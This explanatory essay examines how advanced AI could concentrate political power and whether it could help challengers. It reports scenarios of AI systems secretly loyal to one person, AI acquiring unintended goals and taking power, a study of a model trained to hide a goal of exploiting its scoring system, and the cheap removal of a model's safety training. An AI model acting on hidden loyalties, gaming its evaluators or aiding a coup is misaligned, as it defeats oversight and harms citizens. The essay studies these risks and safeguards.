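A surveillance system can identify people for the police to arrest, but someone still has to make the arrest. Rulers have always needed workers to produce wealth, taxpayers to hand over part of it, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers who needed men and money for their wars had to bargain for them, and that citizens gained many of their rights this way.

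Several writers argue that AI could do so much of the work rulers need from people that rulers would no longer have to bargain for it. No government has yet replaced its army or civil service with machines, so their argument rests on reasoning, hypothetical scenarios and historical comparisons, which are much weaker evidence than a count of coups or elections.

A simple calculation shows why the argument is still worth taking seriously. Suppose a president can overthrow the constitution only if all ten commanders near the capital obey him, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 11 percent. If machines that always obey replace five of them, the chance rises to 33 percent. If machines replace all ten, it rises to 100 percent. Real commanders watch one another and tend to move together, so the true chances would differ, but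 any commander who refused could still stop the coup.

### A coup with hardly any helpers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. The AI systems they consider are far more capable than those of 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors.

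One possibility is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The makers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict, and the robots carry out some illegal orders. Human soldiers can receive equally unclear instructions, but many would still refuse to fire on parliament.

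Another risk is hidden loyalty. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that obey him. He could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could make its successor loyal to him too. Years later, the army might buy a system that passes every test but still takes orders from him. Forethought accepts that this would have been very difficult in 2025, when deceptive models were easy to expose and anyone tampering with a major model would have needed help from colleagues.

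The last is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the best tools for hacking or designing weapons. If a developer's lead compounds, a head start of a few months could become an enormous advantage. An executive or official with sole access could hack an army's robots, build weapons in secret, or get better political and legal advice than any opponent.

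These dangers can reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best research AI could use it to hide loyalties that nobody else's tools can detect. Plotters also might not need to control a whole army. Of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some took only a few battalions because other units didn't intervene.

Forethought doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and each route requires several things to go wrong. For instance, the company's staff, outside auditors and the army's testers would all have to miss a hidden loyalty. The underlying argument is more convincing than the individual scenarios. Mature democracies rarely suffer coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove this protection unless the designers deliberately built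 in a substitute.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tries to seize it. They think economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because these systems needed people to function.

In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. People earn money by working and influence what companies produce by spending it. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human employees will lose business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people will have less influence over what companies produce. They might still live comfortably on government payments or investments. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid them for land and energy, and many people would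 struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

Governments would also depend less on their citizens. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated police would be less likely to refuse orders. If AI drafted and interpreted most laws, people might be unable to understand or challenge them without its help. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to depend less on people too. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out. If AI systems could pass on ideas without people, such beliefs could keep spreading.

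Voters could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $60 billion from taxes on wages. If a fifth of workers go on strike for a year, the government loses $12 billion. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, and wage taxes bring in only $5 billion, the same strike costs the government $1 billion. The strikers may also need the government's payments to buy food.

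Hadshar described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, offices change hands, and the candidate who promises the largest payments wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object. But AI systems from a few large companies help the parties choose their candidates, and a small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in. Voters have little influence over the most important decisions.

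This argument may overstate how much political power depends on work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. Voters can therefore influence governments without economic leverage, as long as officials count the votes honestly and soldiers accept the result. But pensioners have always lived alongside workers whom the state needs. No democracy has yet operated with almost no workers, so it is unclear whether one would survive.

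### Is AI income like oil income?

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that a government with plenty of money from oil or minerals has little financial reason to build schools or fair courts, because it doesn't need productive citizens to tax. A government living on taxes from AI companies would, they argue, be in the same position. They expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because AI could also replace soldiers and officials and, unlike oil and minerals, wouldn't run out.

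They suggest that a rough sign of this would be rich countries coming to depend on taxes from AI and a few related industries about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

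Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income. He found some evidence for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for larger security forces, and their economies may not create the educated, specialised workforce that has helped people elsewhere to organise.

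Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries such as Saudi Arabia might be autocracies for reasons older than their oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800 for some. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

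Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect depended on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and collected far more of the money. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change in Haber and Menaldo's data, oil did seem to hinder democracy in the later period. This plausibly reconciles the results, but it means the evidence for the curse comes from only a few decades.

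If they are right, AI's effect depends on who collects the profits. Most countries will probably buy AI from American or Chinese companies. Their governments may struggle to tax it because a company can often serve customers from a data centre in another country, whereas an oil field can't move abroad. The comparison with oil therefore fits the governments of the leading AI countries better than most others.

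Existing institutions matter too. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. This suggests that AI income would do more to strengthen existing autocrats than to destroy established democracies.

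Autocracies also differ in how they spend the money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

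Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and armed drones could remove this threat, leaving rulers with no need to be generous. That would make AI considerably worse than oil for ordinary people, but we can't tell from the history of oil whether it will happen, because oil states still need human soldiers. They also sell to countries where people earn wages, and it isn't clear who would buy AI's products if most people everywhere had lost their wages. Drago and Laine answer that companies, governments and rich individuals would trade mainly with one another.

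### Could an AI-backed order become permanent?

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs use "extreme power concentration" only for cases where a few people gain power through AI and severely disempower the majority, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. A coup that collapsed after a year would not qualify. Such an order could become entrenched, they write, if the ruler no longer needs allies, ordinary people's labour loses its value, one country's lead in AI keeps growing, AI systems enforce the same values indefinitely, or society becomes unable to function without AI.

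*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, rulers write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and give that AI authority over automated soldiers and police. They store copies in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. As the AI learns and changes, they restart the original copy to check whether the newer version's goals have drifted.

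The economist Bryan Caplan worried about permanent dictatorship before modern AI existed. In a draft quoted by Econlib (2005), he argued that totalitarian regimes last only if they can manage succession. He thought that they have to expose future leaders to foreign ideas to keep up with freer rivals, and that this may weaken those leaders' commitment. He therefore feared world government and any technology that made succession easier. In a later chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, and admitted that this involved guesswork.

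AI could weaken many of the forces that have ended entrenched orders, but each would leave some openings.

| Cause of collapse | How AI might prevent it | What might still go wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Allies turn on the ruler | Machines replace officers and officials | The people who build and maintain the machines could turn on him |
| Mass protest | Automated police follow orders to suppress it | Protesters could sabotage equipment or have AI of their own |
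| The ruler dies | AI keeps enforcing his wishes, or medicine prolongs his life | His instructions may not cover new situations |
| Beliefs change | AI controls what people learn | The ruler himself may change his mind |
| Foreign rivals win | His state gains world dominance, or AI enforces a permanent treaty | Rivals could act before either happens |
| Bad information leads to disaster | AI reports problems without fear of punishment | Every copy of the AI could make the same mistake |

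Lock-in requires far more than a fall in these risks. By Levitsky and Way's count, 71 percent of revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, which implies an annual risk of collapse of about 1.1 percent. If that risk stayed constant, only about one such regime in 90,000 would last a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a regime would need an annual risk below 0.07 percent. For a million years, the risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. Halving the risk of a coup would therefore make a regime more durable, but nowhere near permanent.

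MacAskill accepts that societies have always been in flux, but doubts that this must continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. People have lost control of the future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't foresee new inventions. Technology might eventually remove all of these limits. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the past proves lock-in impossible, but the analogy assumes that history can settle into a lasting state, which is the point in dispute.

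The argument depends most on three assumptions. AI would have to do nearly everything the regime needs, including repairing its own machines. Engineers would have to give it goals that stay the same for centuries and be able to verify that it still has them, which nobody can yet do reliably. The regime would also have to be safe from outsiders. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, whereas a single global power would have no such rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that no totalitarian state has come close to that position. Several states could instead divide the world and let AI enforce the agreement forever, but Hadshar said it wasn't clear the technology would allow this.

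### What rulers would still need

Automation may leave some essential jobs to people. If AI did 95 percent of an army's work, the technicians who did the rest would be very hard to replace. By Olson's logic, they would also organise more easily than a million soldiers would. But a ruler could afford to treat such a small winning coalition extremely well, and most people would gain little from its influence.

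A ruler may also need people who live abroad, such as the staff of the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan. Whoever controls TSMC's supply of chips can pressure a government that needs more of them, although the chips the government already has would keep working for years.

A ruler who can't trust his generals may not be able to trust AI either. The company that built his army's software, or a foreign spy agency, might secretly control it. The software might also have acquired goals that nobody intended. Forethought warns that someone could use an AI like this to seize power and later lose that power to the AI. The ruler probably couldn't check the AI's goals himself, so he would depend on engineers, who could become as dangerous to him as his generals were. He could divide his forces among several AI systems, but they might then cooperate less well in a war. These risks might persuade a secure ruler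 to keep human soldiers, but a ruler who expected a coup soon might accept them.

The owners of AI companies have reason to fear an all-powerful ruler, because they keep their companies only as long as courts and police protect their property. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and the state later broke up his oil company, Yukos. This risk gives AI companies' owners good reason to defend independent courts, and they have plenty of money to do so. But they could also protect themselves through a private deal with the ruler, as many Russian businessmen did, and an owner whose machines could defeat the state's forces wouldn't need courts at all.

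80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that competition may keep power spread out if AI research doesn't suddenly accelerate, if cheaper methods let more companies build leading models, or if companies keep selling their best models to the public. Today no country earns much more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 percent. But rivalry between countries encourages armies to automate before they have adequate safeguards.

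Companies can also restrain governments, up to a point. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain and made an agreement with OpenAI. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. It showed that a supplier can refuse a government's terms, and that the government may punish it and find another supplier.

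### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to build AI that obeys the law rather than a particular person. It would refuse to help with a coup even if the order came from the president or the head of the company that made it. This could work better than relying on soldiers' consciences, because every copy would refuse. But an argument or technical trick that got one copy to obey would probably work on all of them.

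A law-abiding AI also gives little protection against a ruler who can change the law. It would have enforced most of the laws and constitutional amendments that Fidesz used to entrench itself in Hungary. In a constitutional crisis, the AI might have to decide whether a president or a court was right about the law. Forethought therefore recommends additional rules, such as a ban on using government AI to help the ruling party.

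Another proposal is to require several people to authorise important military orders, so that no individual controls enough machines to stage a coup. Judges might also be able to veto some orders. This would restore some of the protection that ten separate commanders provide, but only if the leader can't appoint and dismiss everyone whose approval he needs. Armies may resist any procedure that slows them down in an emergency.

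Auditors could look for hidden loyalties before a government uses a system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The experiment shows that audits can work when auditors have enough access. But the concealed goal was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, and the model wasn't more capable than the people investigating it. A loyalty hidden by a much more advanced AI could be far harder to find.

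Armies could also buy AI from several independent companies, so that one hidden loyalty or software flaw wouldn't affect every machine. Sharing the most capable systems with legislatures, courts and outside auditors would make these institutions harder for a president or executive to outwit. But some of these systems could help criminals or foreign enemies, so Forethought would give the public access only where that is safe enough.

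A safeguard against one group can strengthen another. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits might stop a company from planning a coup, but could also prevent a well-meaning company from hiding a way to switch off its AI if the government misused it. Government supervision of AI companies could likewise give officials more opportunity to seize the technology.

A leader determined to seize power would try to remove all these safeguards. Forethought argues that the safeguards could still prevent many coups, because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Powerful people also have reason to support the safeguards while they don't know who will control the best AI. Whoever gains control will no longer need that protection.

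## Could AI make power easier to contest?

Many people who would gain from challenging an incumbent lack the time, money or expertise to do it. AI could help them draft a legal complaint, search a city's contracts for signs of fraud, or work out what thousands of people agree on. Researchers have tested some of these uses, with mixed results. But incumbents can use the same tools, so making it easier to organise doesn't automatically favour challengers.

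### Who gains when organising gets cheaper?

Suppose a landlord charges each of 1,000 tenants an unlawful $300 fee, and winning everyone's money back would take $500 worth of legal research and paperwork. A tenant who did this alone would lose $200 overall, so nobody does, which is the collective action problem again. The landlord has $300,000 at stake and will readily spend $500 on a defence. If AI halves both costs to $250, the gap between tenant and landlord narrows, because a single tenant would now gain $50 by acting, while the landlord only saves $250 on a defence they would have paid for anyway.

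The gap between producers and households wouldn't narrow in the earlier example of the sugar tariff. If the cost of a lobbying campaign fell from $2 million to $1 million, the producers would still pay for one and the households still wouldn't, because each household has only $1 at stake. Halving the cost helps a large group when the new cost is less than what one member, or a few friends, could gain.

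Cheaper work may also change nothing if the side that does more of it wins. If the tenants have $2,000 for legal work and the landlord has $20,000, halving the price lets both buy twice as much, but the landlord can still buy ten times as much. The tenants gain ground only if each extra piece of work helps less than the one before, for instance because a judge needs one good argument from each side and learns little from the tenth.

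There is little direct evidence that AI has helped large groups to organise. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, mapped projects that use AI to support democracy and found them fragmented and "boutique".

### Legal help for people without lawyers

A little help from AI could sometimes change the outcome of a lawsuit. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that American courts had decided more than 70 percent of debt collection lawsuits by default over the previous decade, usually because the borrower never responded. Help with writing a competent reply could matter a great deal to a borrower, while help with filing lawsuits could matter less to collectors, who already file thousands of them.

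The best early evidence comes from studies of trained people. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz randomly assigned 60 law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly better. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most. Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim (2024) gave American legal aid workers access to AI tools, and about 90 percent said they became more productive. Neither study measured whether clients won more cases. Newer models are far more capable, but a tenant may still be less able than a law student to notice a mistake in a draft.

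Companies' claims about such services need checking too. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

Collectors could also use AI to sue more people. If a lawsuit costs $150 to file, nobody will sue over a $100 debt, but if AI cuts the cost to $75, suing becomes worthwhile. A fair test would therefore have to follow what happens when both sides have AI.

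### Finding corruption in public contracts

Brazil's federal comptroller uses a program called Alice to check government purchases. According to the OECD's *Robot Alice*, which gives the comptroller's own figures, Alice checked 190,923 purchases for about 40 kinds of risk in 2023. Its alerts led to 203 audits, covering R$27 billion of spending. These audits take eight days, while traditional ones take more than 400, so auditors can intervene before the government spends the money. Between 2019 and 2022, officials suspended or cancelled tenders worth more than R$9.7 billion after alerts from Alice.

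These results are encouraging, but nobody compared them with what auditors would have found without Alice. A suspended tender may also contain an honest error.

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a program on the budgets of Brazilian municipalities and the results of past audits, then simulated using it to decide where to send auditors. In the simulation, targeted audits found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. However, mayors who learned what triggered an audit might change how they recorded their spending. Random audits are harder to anticipate, and harder for a government to steer towards its opponents.

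In a trial in Senegal, an algorithm chose tax audits less well than inspectors did. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, let inspectors choose half of the country's annual audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own, and the algorithm's audits detected 89 percent less tax evasion. Another version of the study puts the shortfall at 47 percent. The data were poor, and the inspectors had information about local businesses that the algorithm lacked. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning system would have raised the amount detected only moderately.

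More checking can protect incumbents. *Distortion by Audit*, a study of public purchasing in Chile, found that audits made officials less likely to hold competitive auctions and made existing suppliers more likely to win contracts. Auctions involve more rules than direct contracts, so auditors ran more than twice as many checks on them and found twice as many infractions. Officials could reduce their risk of being faulted by contracting directly. AI might reduce this bias against auctions by making it easier to check direct contracts just as thoroughly, but it could worsen the bias if it only found more paperwork errors in auctions. Chile is planning a randomised trial of AI in procurement, described in J-PAL's *Scaling AI in Public Procurement to Enhance Competition and Performance*, which will measure whether more firms bid and whether prices fall.

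In all these cases the state runs the audits. Journalists and opposition parties could run their own if they had the records, but *Building Useful & Usable AI* (Wagner, Inchauspe and Sams, 2025) reports that governments publish only 2.8 percent of procurement documents as open data.

Albania shows the danger of trusting a tool without asking who runs it. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made an AI system called Diella a government minister and promised that public tenders would be completely free of corruption. An opposition member of parliament warned in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (El País, 2026) that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the people deploying it lack integrity. Prosecutors now allege that officials at the agency that built and manages Diella rigged tenders for a criminal group. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para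 combatir la corrupción* (El País, Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone misused Diella itself. A year after Diella's appointment, though, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development.

### Finding common ground

People who want change often disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

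Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings like votes. Members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, which the system then revises.

The study had 5,734 participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that these people discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that a real citizens'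 assembly would hear.

A 56 percent preference is a modest advantage. Speed may matter more, because the AI wrote a statement in seconds while human mediators took several minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that such a system could in principle serve very large groups, but the experiments used groups of about five. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't save participants effort, since they still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

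Whoever runs the mediator also has some power over the result. Suppose five people rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average and would win a majority vote, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose the second. Each of these rules is defensible, and an operator who could see the ratings first could pick whichever rule gave the result it wanted. A government can also ignore a statement it doesn't like.

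### Bargaining over data

AI companies need text, images and other information that millions of people produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate over how this information is used. These organisations could demand payment, reports on how companies use the data, or limits on what companies build with it.

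They argue that if 1,000 people can copy and supply the same article at almost no cost, competition pushes its price towards zero, even if it was expensive to write. Large companies can still profit by combining huge amounts of information, so they gain far more from it than the people who produce it. Vincent and colleagues fear that people will eventually stop producing information for the public, which would harm the AI companies too.

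This proposal is untested. Film and television writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a long strike in 2023, but they already had a union and could stop work. A data union has less leverage if a company has already copied its members' work or can buy similar material from people who didn't join. Vincent and colleagues therefore want producers to block unauthorised copying, and governments to make clear that bargaining together doesn't break competition law. They also doubt that ordinary regulation will be enough, partly because of AI companies' political influence. That influence could also stop governments from helping data unions.

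### Persuasion for both sides

Persuasion is useful to both challengers and incumbents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again.

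Talking with AI moved opinions about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9. The debaters could prepare and win bonuses of up to £1,000. Extra coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p and canvassers raised it by 7p.

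Among the people researchers could survey again, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when researchers followed up after about four and a half months. Outside an experiment, few people will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

AI might help a small party that can't afford canvassers more than one that already employs thousands, but only if the small party can reach voters. Suppose a ruling party can message five million people and a new party can message 50,000, and AI doubles the number each persuades from 10 to 20 per thousand. The ruling party gains another 50,000 supporters and the new party another 500. The new party would catch up somewhat only if a lack of volunteers, rather than a lack of contacts, had been holding it back.

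The technology also does not reliably favour whoever is telling the truth. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone had equal access to the AI, the companies supplying it could gain power because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Who controls access?

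A campaign that relies on a company's hosted model can suddenly lose access to it. The company might close the campaign's account, raise its prices or make the next version refuse political work, perhaps under pressure from a government. Komaitis's *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026) contrasts this dependence with the early internet, where people could publish and build without permission. He puts the chance that AI will help democracy on balance at "effectively zero". That estimate is far too confident, because he accepts that open-source and locally run models can give users more control but dismisses them as exceptions.

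Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, but they still need a computer that can run it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, too much for an ordinary laptop's memory. A campaign could rent a server, but the server's owner could then cut it off. Vincent and colleagues also warn that open models may not spread power much if using them profitably takes a lot of capital.

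The state may also have a better model. This matters little to a borrower answering a lawsuit or a journalist looking for suspicious contracts, because they only need a model that is good enough for the task. Open-weight models that trail the best by a few months could be very useful for such work. They would help much less in a direct contest, such as when protest organisers try to hide from security services that have a stronger model and everyone's phone records.

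### The dispute over wide access

The best argument for letting everyone have powerful models is that any restriction requires someone to decide who gets access. That would probably be governments and large AI companies, which are also most able to use AI to entrench themselves. If only they have the best systems, nobody else can check those systems for hidden loyalties or build rivals to them. Societies can often recover from ordinary misuse, but they may be unable to reverse a concentration of power that leaves its opponents with no means of resisting. Supporters also say that critics should count only the risk that open models add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that researchers had rarely shown how much these models added to the risks from existing tools such as search engines.

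The security case against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't recall them if the release proves a mistake, or prevent others from removing the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Some attacks also need only one attacker. Suppose a model would enable one user in ten million to make a dangerous virus. If 100 million people had the model, about ten of them could make the virus. If only 10,000 had it, the chance that any of them could would be about one in a thousand, and vetting could reduce it further. A catastrophic attack might also give a government an excuse to take emergency powers. Open models help autocrats too, because a police force that runs its own copy doesn't need a supplier's permission.

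These arguments conflict less if developers can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. A model can help a tenants' group with leases without knowing how to make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model kept its other abilities and resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, although it could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Hacking is harder to separate because people who repair software need to find the same flaws as people who attack it.
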